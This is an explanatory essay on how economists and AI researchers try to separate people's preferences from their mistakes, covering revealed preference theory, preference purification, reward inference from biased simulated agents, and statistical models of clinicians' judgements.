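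Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict step (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Such cycles are therefore the only possible evidence against the assumption of utility maximisation.

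The test detects inconsistency, so it misses mistakes that people make consistently. Someone who chose B over A every time because of a bias would pass, and under the theory we would conclude that she prefers B. When somebody fails, the test doesn't show which choice was wrong. The woman in the example may love pears and have misread a price in the second week, or her choice in the first week may have been the mistake.

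Even if people were perfectly rational, their choices alone wouldn't show what makes them better off. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who always shares when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because she would feel guilty otherwise, in which case she'd be happier if nobody gave her the opportunity. She is rational and makes the same choices in either case. If a person's well-being can depend on the options she didn't take, any behaviour is consistent with any claim about which situations make her better off.

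### Choices that change with the setting

People also choose differently for reasons that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. The median valuation of a mug was $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and a sum of money, and $7.12 among students who first received the mug and could then sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from these choices whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

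In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to handle such reversals without deciding who is mistaken. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting, such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that a policymaker would consider irrelevant. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

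This relation has no cycles, so a policymaker who follows it can't go through a series of switches and end up with something worse than the starting option. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person makes.

However, the rule often cannot rank two options. If one student held both valuations of the mug, the rule would rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $3, but it couldn't rank the mug against $5. The rule works best when the setting has little effect on choices. As the two valuations approach each other, the range of prices it can't rank against the mug shrinks, and its ranking approaches that of ordinary revealed preference.

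The rule can't rank A and B in the running example, since the person sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. Removing the noise wouldn't help, because her choices would still conflict if she always chose A in situation 1 and B in situation 2.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people. A would rank first if the analyst excluded situation 2, and B would rank first if the analyst excluded situation 1. They accept that the analyst cannot tell from patterns of choice which situation to exclude. For example, if somebody chooses one option the day before and the opposite on the day, we could trust the earlier choice because it was free from temptation, or the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

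### Mistakes about facts

Some mistakes are easier to identify because they involve beliefs we can check. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) propose starting with a weak assumption about preferences, such as that people want money, so that people's bets reveal their beliefs. Researchers can then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to interpret other choices.

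Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times in a row. A woman can bet on tails, which pays $1 with 45% probability if tails comes up, or on heads, which pays $1 with 55% probability if heads comes up. Her overall chance of winning is 22.5% with tails and 27.5% with heads. If she bets on tails, she must think tails is more than 55% likely. After six tails she makes the opposite mistake, so she seems to believe the gambler's fallacy that the other side is "due".

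Knowing this, we can learn about her tastes from choices that would otherwise make no sense. After six heads, she prefers to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and after six tails she prefers the opposite. In both cases she chooses to get blueberries on the outcome she thinks is more likely, so she must like blueberries more. Kőszegi and Rabin write that her preferences are "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior".

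Her choices are also consistent with her being perfectly rational and enjoying bets on changes in coin flips. Few people would believe this explanation, and we would learn nothing from it about blueberries. The normative assumption here is that her desire for money doesn't depend on the coin, which is among the least controversial assumptions of this kind.

The method could solve situation 2 if the person's bias came from a false belief. Suppose A pays 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. In situation 2 she thinks it pays only one time in ten, so she expects only 2 on average, which would explain her choices. A bet on whether A will pay would reveal her belief, and correcting it would show that A is better. But if she chooses B because it pays today and A pays tomorrow, she may have no false belief to correct.

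Bets are harder to interpret when people already have something at stake. An investor who owns shares will be poorer after a crash and may value an extra dollar more then, which affects her bets about the market. Bets about one's own behaviour are also hard to interpret, because someone who bets that she will exercise may expect to do so or may want the bet to motivate her.

Sometimes the bets show that a person made a mistake but not which one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but then asks for them during labour. She may have been unable to imagine beforehand how bad the pain would be, in which case the later choice is better for her. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a considered wish for a natural birth, in which case the earlier choice is better. She mispredicted her behaviour either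 way, so Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations, as economists do with competing theories.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

All these attempts to correct mistakes assume that the person has underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification". They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that its supporters do not explain how the inner agent thinks or why its preferences would be coherent.

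The main example is a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. We might try to find his real preference by asking what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has Joe's feelings, but also unlimited intelligence and memory, complete information and total self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't favour either option, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking the more prominent one, just as Joe does.

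If we insist that a rational person must always have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that we could discover this invented ranking, or that it would be Joe's in any meaningful sense. If they are right, more data or a better model of Joe's errors would not help in such cases, because there is no correct answer to find.

Some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, some consumers pick a supplier that charges them more. We can identify this error without a theory of their preferences because price provides an outside standard for ranking the options.

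Other philosophers and economists have defended purification. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that one of their main targets, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purified preferences make sense without an inner agent if rationality is, roughly, a matter of how a person's preferences fit together instead of a process of reasoning. This avoids the implausible psychology, but it doesn't by itself settle how to value the mug, since a student could apply either $3.12 or $7.12 consistently.

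### Unlimited data and better-than-human decisions

In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought the general problem was still wide open, even in this idealised form.

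His argument starts from the purpose of inferring goals. If we only want a machine to act as well as a person, an accurate model of her behaviour is enough. To do better, the machine also needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

We can't tell from more accurate predictions whether a model has labelled the right parts of her behaviour as mistakes. All three rows of the running example's table have the same log loss, so no amount of training on her choices would favour the first.

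Christiano also doubts that a model of human error would be simpler than a complete model of human behaviour. He describes decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If we looked for the one thing the brain optimises, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He suspects progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well defined, which is close to what Infante and colleagues believe about Joe.

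He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When somebody drives, we can safely assume that she wants to arrive quickly and without crashing, and that her errors are fairly simple. He doesn't expect such assumptions to work for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to driving too, so the difference is that almost everyone would accept the same normative assumptions about driving.

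### Ways to supply the missing assumption

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree with each other about it. If a man tries three keys in a lock and then kicks the door, everyone watching will conclude that he wants to get in. Because their result applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

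This approach assumes that people's shared judgements about what counts as an error are correct. These judgements seem reliable for locked doors, but people may not recognise a bias that everybody shares. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, and that people are partly unaware of their own. Where judgements differ between cultures, somebody also has to decide whose to use.

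Asking people what they want can't by itself remove the ambiguity, because what a person says is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes her answer to every possible question. We would also have to assume that her answers are more reliable than her other actions, at least on some subjects. That assumption is often reasonable, but Infante and colleagues note that people judging how satisfied they are with their lives give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

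We can also try to correct the answers. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for how a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who previously gave inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient may misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both distortions and chooses according to the preferences that remain. This assumes that the distortions are errors, but a patient who especially fears losing her sight may not consider that fear a bias.

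A third possibility is to let people reconsider. The statistician Leonard Savage helped develop expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but his own answers violated it when he first saw a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000.

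Savage then rewrote each option as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each problem, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. The other 11 offer the same choice in both problems. He decided that only those 11 tickets should matter, and he changed his second answer.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people revise choices that conflict with principles they endorse. Participants in a laboratory first reported which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with an incentive to answer truthfully. They then chose between lotteries, and when a choice conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than inconsistency alone, because the participants themselves decided whether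 to change the choice or give up the principle.

The result doesn't seem to hold for every kind of choice. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez applied a similar procedure to economic games, in which people often depart from what theorists consider rational. They concluded that most of these departures came from preferences rather than mistakes.

Both experiments rely on the assumption that a person's later choice is closer to what she really wants. Savage's change of mind seems like an improvement partly because we can follow his argument. But in a 1974 study of the Allais problems, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. It can be hard to tell whether someone who changes her mind this way has discovered her preference or given in to a persuasive experimenter.

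Finally, researchers can limit the planners they consider plausible, for example by assuming that people make mistakes only when paying closer attention isn't worth the effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test of whether a pattern of apparent mistakes fits this assumption. The assumption excludes many planners, including the one in situation 2. If the person can recognise that situation and knows what A and B are worth, she could do better by always choosing A, which takes no extra attention. A researcher who trusted the assumption would have to conclude that she had a good reason for choosing B.

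*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes instead that people stop making mistakes about an option once they have experienced it. This would identify A as the better action if the person had tried both actions before situation 1 but had never tried A before situation 2. The assumption probably works well for ice cream flavours and less well for addiction. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin users said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who hadn't. Everyone was choosing for the same future situation, so years of experience had not taught them to allow for how they felt at the time.

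Some researchers try to learn the planner from data, but this also requires assumptions, such as that people are nearly rational or that their true rewards are known in some training cases.

Seeing how somebody reached a decision might help us infer their preferences when behaviour alone is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, but he has been betting as though he does. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

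Her call is rational in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. Even then, we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. With a human Alice, we would have to work out which activity in her brain represented the money and which represented Bob.

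## Simulated people with known biases

It is hard to check whether a reward function inferred from a real person's behaviour is right, so researchers test their methods on simulated people. These are programs that pursue a reward function the researcher wrote and make mistakes the researcher built in. In these tests, a learner given the form of the mistakes, or trained on enough cases where the reward is known, can often recover most of the reward, but a learner with the wrong model of the mistakes can do worse than one that does not use the person's behaviour at all.

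### Why researchers simulate people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that volunteers couldn't replace simulated people, because an experimenter can't assign someone a bias and real people have many at once, including some that nobody has discovered. Asking volunteers to state their reward functions doesn't help much, because their answers may be biased too.

In a simulation, as in the running example, the true values are known. Researchers usually score a learner in one of two ways. They can compute the optimal policy for the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. Or they can list the possible reward functions and compute the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true one. A learner that assigns equal probability to four possible reward functions has a log loss of 1.39.

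### Inferring a weakness along with a preference

An early study, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), simulated people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop and goes in. She would have gone to a closer branch if she had wanted a donut from the start, and would have kept walking if she had wanted the café throughout. Her route is a mistake under either preference, so a learner that allows only for random noise has to attribute it to random error.

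Evans and colleagues gave their learner more possible explanations for a person's choices. The person might discount the future hyperbolically, might or might not foresee her own changes of mind, and might have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. The learner starts with every combination of these traits and preferences equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on the route she takes.

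Suppose Alice sets off for the café but gives in when she reaches the donut shop. A donut is worth 6 to her, and she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. She starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the café, so she sets off for the café only if its value divided by 6 is more than 6/4, which means it is worth more than 9. At the donut shop's door, the donut counts in full and the café is two steps away. She gives in only if the café's value divided by 3 is less than 6, which means it is worth less than 18. This single route therefore shows that she prefers the café, which she values at between 9 and 18.

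Other routes are ambiguous. Someone who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to the café. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the same walk also fits someone who wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, so the learner keeps both explanations.

In the last test, the same person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. When its model left out hyperbolic discounting, it inferred that she preferred donuts.

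Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of human observers instead of scoring them against a true reward. When 120 people rated explanations for the two routes, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. Other people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker liked or believed. Their three leading explanations matched the learner's, but both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the three-trip test, 27 of 50 observers (54%) thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that observers share the learner's view. Even clear agreement wouldn't prove the inference correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

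### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to specify each possible bias in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a learner could discover the bias instead. Its simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some people discounted hyperbolically, and either foresaw their changes of mind or did not. Others planned only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. An optimal planner brought the number of types to six, and a noisy version of each made twelve.

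Even unlimited data can't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and tried two ways of adding the missing information. In the first, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It trained a neural network to predict the person's policies from those rewards, then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards for the other 1,000 tasks. In the second, the learner was given none of the rewards and relied on the assumption that the person was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

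The results below are percentages of the maximum possible reward.

| How the learner models the person | All twelve types | Hyperbolic, unaware of it | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67 | 86 | 53 |
| Network trained to plan with softmax noise | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| Network that starts optimal, then learns the bias | 86 | 88 | 76 |
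| Network that learns the bias from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation, assuming no mistakes | 72 | 96 | 48 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the network planned imperfectly, which lowered its scores considerably. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network with known rewards recovered 87%. For the hyperbolic demonstrator without noise, ignoring the bias and planning exactly (96%) worked better than learning the bias with the network (91%). The planted biases seem to have been fairly harmless in these grids, because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. Noise did more damage, and the exact calculation recovered only 9% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made softmax errors.

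Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved. The network that learned everything from scratch predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, more than any other method, but recovered only 3% of the reward. The exact calculation predicted 26% and recovered 98%. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which makes prediction harder, but the best predictor of the person's actions was still almost useless for inferring what the person wanted.

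In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planner and trained a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to predict reward directly from behaviour. On the 2019 grids, this network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards in every case. The difficulty in 2019 therefore came largely from the planning network.

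They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations that no imitator could use. In one test, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. An arm trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal throughout, and one trained on the true reward scored 0.96. An arm trained by imitation scored below zero, meaning it moved away from the goal on average. In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrator only reached towards the target and never touched the object. Training on the inferred reward gave a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

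The method works because a consistent mistake is as informative as a correct action once the learner has been taught how to interpret it. Suppose a learner has seen many choices like those in situation 2 and knows from the true rewards that the person picks the better option only 30% of the time. If the person then picks C over D in a new choice of the same kind, the learner should be 70% confident that D is better.

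This requires many examples with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 on the circling demonstrations and from 0.78 to 0.02 on a pick-and-place version. When the labels missed parts of the space the arm could reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, which the arm then exploited. The new behaviour must also come from the same mixture of people and tasks as the training examples.

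### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner knows exactly how the person is irrational.

Each simulated bias comes from changing one part of the equation that a rational planner uses to value actions. Changing the transition probabilities produces an optimist, who thinks good outcomes are more likely than they are, or someone who believes they can control chance events. Changing the discounting produces a short-sighted person. Other changes produce someone who dreads losses, or who cares only about the most intense moment of an experience.

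The tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the type and strength of the bias and watched up to 30 steps of behaviour. For seven of the eight types of irrationality, at least one strength of the bias gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality. The exception was the distorted view of gains and losses. Irrationality can therefore help inference, but many strengths of bias made it worse, especially the extreme ones.

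In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. The functions differed, for example, in how much the driver cared about speed.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss | Reward from optimising the estimate, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 86% |

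The last column comes from a different inference method, which estimates a single reward function. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the learner did no better than guessing, which has a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, a mistake that revealed their preference. The learner would get a log loss of 0.69 by narrowing four possibilities down to two.

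Slips can help in the same way. If B is worth 6, a softmax person with a temperature of 4.7 would choose A 70% of the time when A is worth 10 and 55% of the time when it is worth 7, while a perfectly rational person would always choose A in both cases. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decisions of this kind, an observer can fully identify which reward a person has from a softmax policy but can learn nothing about it from a rational one.

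### When the learner has the wrong model

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed softmax noise instead of the person's actual bias, it often did worse than if it had no data on the person's behaviour.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner is told that one of A and B is worth 10 and the other 6, and starts with equal probability on both possibilities. It is then given ten choices from situation 2, seven of them B. If it models these as softmax choices at a temperature of 4.7, it calculates that B is about 30 times as likely as A to be the better option. A is actually better, so the learner gives the truth a probability of only 3%, for a log loss of 3.4. Ignoring the choices would have given 50% and a log loss of 0.69. A learner with the bias included in its model would have given the truth 97%.

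An approximate model of the bias is often good enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. Confusing short-sightedness caused by a hard limit on planning with short-sightedness caused by steep discounting also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

A wrong model sometimes fits poorly enough for a researcher to notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) simulated drivers who plan as if some objects on the road weren't there. One driver tended to overlook ice, and so drove over two icy patches between traffic cones. The paper then fitted a standard model, in which the driver notices everything but might enjoy driving on ice. Even with adjustable noise and discounting, the fitted driver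 mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In situation 2, however, a softmax model that ranks B above A fits the choices perfectly, so a researcher would see no mismatch.

Banerjee and colleagues also reversed the usual problem by giving the learner the reward and having it infer the bias. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, cones and parked cars. The learner recovered these tendencies well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that even drivers inclined to overlook one usually paid attention, so their bias rarely showed. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, from about 12 minutes of driving each, in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The surrounding cars in those scenes followed their recorded paths.

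No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose a person can set a throttle anywhere between 0 and 1, the record contains the setting 0.62, and people with one particular reward function are unusually likely to choose settings extremely close to 0.62. If the range of favoured settings is narrow enough, this tendency barely changes their overall behaviour, so a model that omits it has a very small KL divergence from the truth. But the likelihood depends on the probability density at exactly 0.62, which the tendency makes much higher. Inference with the correct model would therefore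 select that reward function, while inference with the slightly wrong model could select a very different one.

Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, since the quirk has to fall exactly where the data are. They prove a more reassuring result for models whose log-likelihood has a single, clearly curved peak:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

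Here θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward and θ̃ is the fitted list. The person's policy is π*, the researcher's model of it is π̃, and c measures how sharply the peak curves. With unlimited data, the model's log loss at the true reward exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence, so the fitted reward can lower the loss by at most that much. If the peak is sharply curved, two rewards with such similar losses must be close together.

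Suppose a softmax model gives the person a 70% chance of choosing A, but a slight bias lowers her actual rate to 63%. The KL divergence is 0.011, and the bound limits the error in the fitted gap between A and B to 0.33T, where T is the temperature. The actual error is 0.32T. The true gap is 0.85T, so the fitted model still ranks A above B. In situation 2 she chooses A only 30% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.34, and the bound allows an error of up to 1.8T, which is more than enough that the fitted model could rank B above A.

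The condition about the peak can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing somebody go up then supports two separate ranges of rewards. In their simulations, however, small errors in the model of the person always led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, short-sighted people, and pilots in a moon-landing game who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

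### Estimating how reliable someone is

A researcher who can't identify a person's bias can still measure how often the person errs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), keep the softmax model but fit its rationality parameter, 1/T, to each person. They fit it by giving the person a goal the learner knows and watching how well she pursues it, then use the fitted value to infer her unknown goals.

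In simulated grids, the calibration used 20 demonstrations, five for each of four known rewards. When people made softmax errors, the fitted softmax parameter worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the common default of 1 when people were very noisy. Fitting it also helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared only about the most intense moment. It didn't help with optimists, and for all the biases, the fitted softmax model often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

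Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's rationality does more harm than underestimating it. A mistake's probability under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises, so the learner can become confident of the wrong answer. In the ten choices from situation 2, halving the assumed rationality raises the learner's probability for the truth from 3% to 15%. The person picks the better option less than half the time in choices like these, so if the learner calibrates on similar choices, the best-fitting rationality is zero, and it ignores her choices and stays at 50%. Calibration prevents the harm, but it can't turn her biased choices into evidence for A, as a model of the bias would.

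Horter and colleagues object to a different feature of this approach. Lowering the rationality parameter for every answer to a question that tends to trigger a bias also discounts the answers of people who avoided it, so their method sets the parameter separately for each response.

### Real people with assigned goals

Several studies have used real volunteers instead of simulated people and told them what to aim for. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to demonstrate routes through a grid with slippery controls and to compare pairs of routes, under five assigned reward functions. They fitted each person's rationality on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting rationality improved inference from the demonstrations, which were difficult to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when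 the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then request more comparisons.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the moon-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained an imitator on them to represent the human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this imitator with a near-optimal pilot. The learner located the landing pad more accurately as the models came closer to the imitator. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved each model by adding more of the imitator, which was the correct model and which a researcher wouldn't normally have. The learner's data also came from the imitator, which averaged over the ten players' individual habits.

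More recent experiments mostly use comparisons or ratings instead of demonstrations. In *CRED* (2026), 25 volunteers compared robot behaviours according to instructions that defined the true reward. On a tabletop task, the rewards that the new method inferred had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught volunteers a reward function, then tested whether training them or showing them extra information would make their comparisons fit the learner's model better.

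Real people still behave differently from simulated ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked eight people to rate recordings of a simulated robot. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to recordings that earned similar rewards. They may have been inconsistent, or cared about something the official reward left out. Assigning people a goal doesn't remove this doubt, because a volunteer told to maximise a score may also want to finish quickly or try something fun.

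### What the researcher supplies

Every successful learner in these studies received information that choices alone can't provide.

| Study | What the learner received | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The form of each possible bias | Which biases were present, their strength, and the preferences |
| Shah and colleagues, main method | The true rewards for 7,000 tasks | The bias, then the other rewards |
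| Chan and colleagues | The bias and its strength | The reward |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Behaviour under a few known rewards | How noisy the person was, then the other rewards |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The reward and the form of each bias | The strength of each bias |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Behaviour paired with known rewards | The rewards for new behaviour |

The researcher can supply these facts because the researcher invented the person. The simulations don't test whether anyone could supply them correctly for a real person.

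Two papers from May 2026 try to rely on less knowledge of the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) needs only an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, and keeps every reward function consistent with those limits. Suppose the person in situation 2 loses at most 2.8 per decision on average. Since she chooses A 30% of the time, A could be worth up to 4 more than B, or B up to 9.3 more than A. Now add a second person with the same preferences who chooses A 90% of the time and loses at most 0.4. B can then be worth at most 0.44 more than A, while A can still be worth up to 4 more. Together, the two limits strongly suggest that A is better, but setting them requires knowing how good each demonstrator is.

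*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still getting better at a task. Even if their average regret shrinks towards zero, their full preferences can't necessarily be recovered, because they may stop trying inferior actions without showing how they rank those actions. The paper obtains general guarantees by assuming softmax choices, which again assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions.

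Most of the simulations also give the simulated person a single bias and keep it the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. This matters most for the methods that learn from known rewards. A learner trained only on choices like those in situation 2 would learn that the person's less frequent choice is usually the better one. If it applied the same rule in situation 1, it would choose B every time and earn 6, whereas copying her would earn 8.8.

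## Statistical models of professionals compared with the professionals

Some professional judgements are predictions, which researchers can later check against outcomes. They can therefore compare an expert with a statistical model of her judgements without knowing her preferences. In most such tests, a simple formula fitted to the expert's judgements predicts slightly better than she does, because it is consistent. A formula fitted to the outcomes usually does better still, often by a wide margin.

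### Copying a clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, starts with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. She seldom learns what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. But her ratings are on file, along with what psychologists call cues, which are facts about each call such as the number of past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon.

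A linear regression finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce her ratings. If her departures from the formula follow a bell curve, this is the same as maximum likelihood, so the formula is an imitator trained only on decisions. Replacing the expert with it is called judgmental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a firm diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which served as the correct answer. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings from the same scores.

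Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The clinicians averaged 0.28, and the formulas that copied them averaged 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they copied. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate.

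A regression fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses scored 0.46, which was 0.18 above the average clinician. A model fitted to the clinicians' judgments scored 0.03 above that average. The best of the 29 clinicians scored 0.39.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens, since we see the thing we want to know about only through the cues. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation that shows where a judge's accuracy comes from. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judge's ratings and the other predicting the outcome:

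$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Average for Goldberg's clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How well a linear formula can predict the outcome | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How well a linear formula can predict the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.68 |
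| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The equation follows from splitting both the ratings and the outcome into a linear part and a remainder. In a regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with every cue, so neither remainder correlates with either linear part. Accuracy is therefore the sum of two terms, the first from the linear parts and the second from the remainders.

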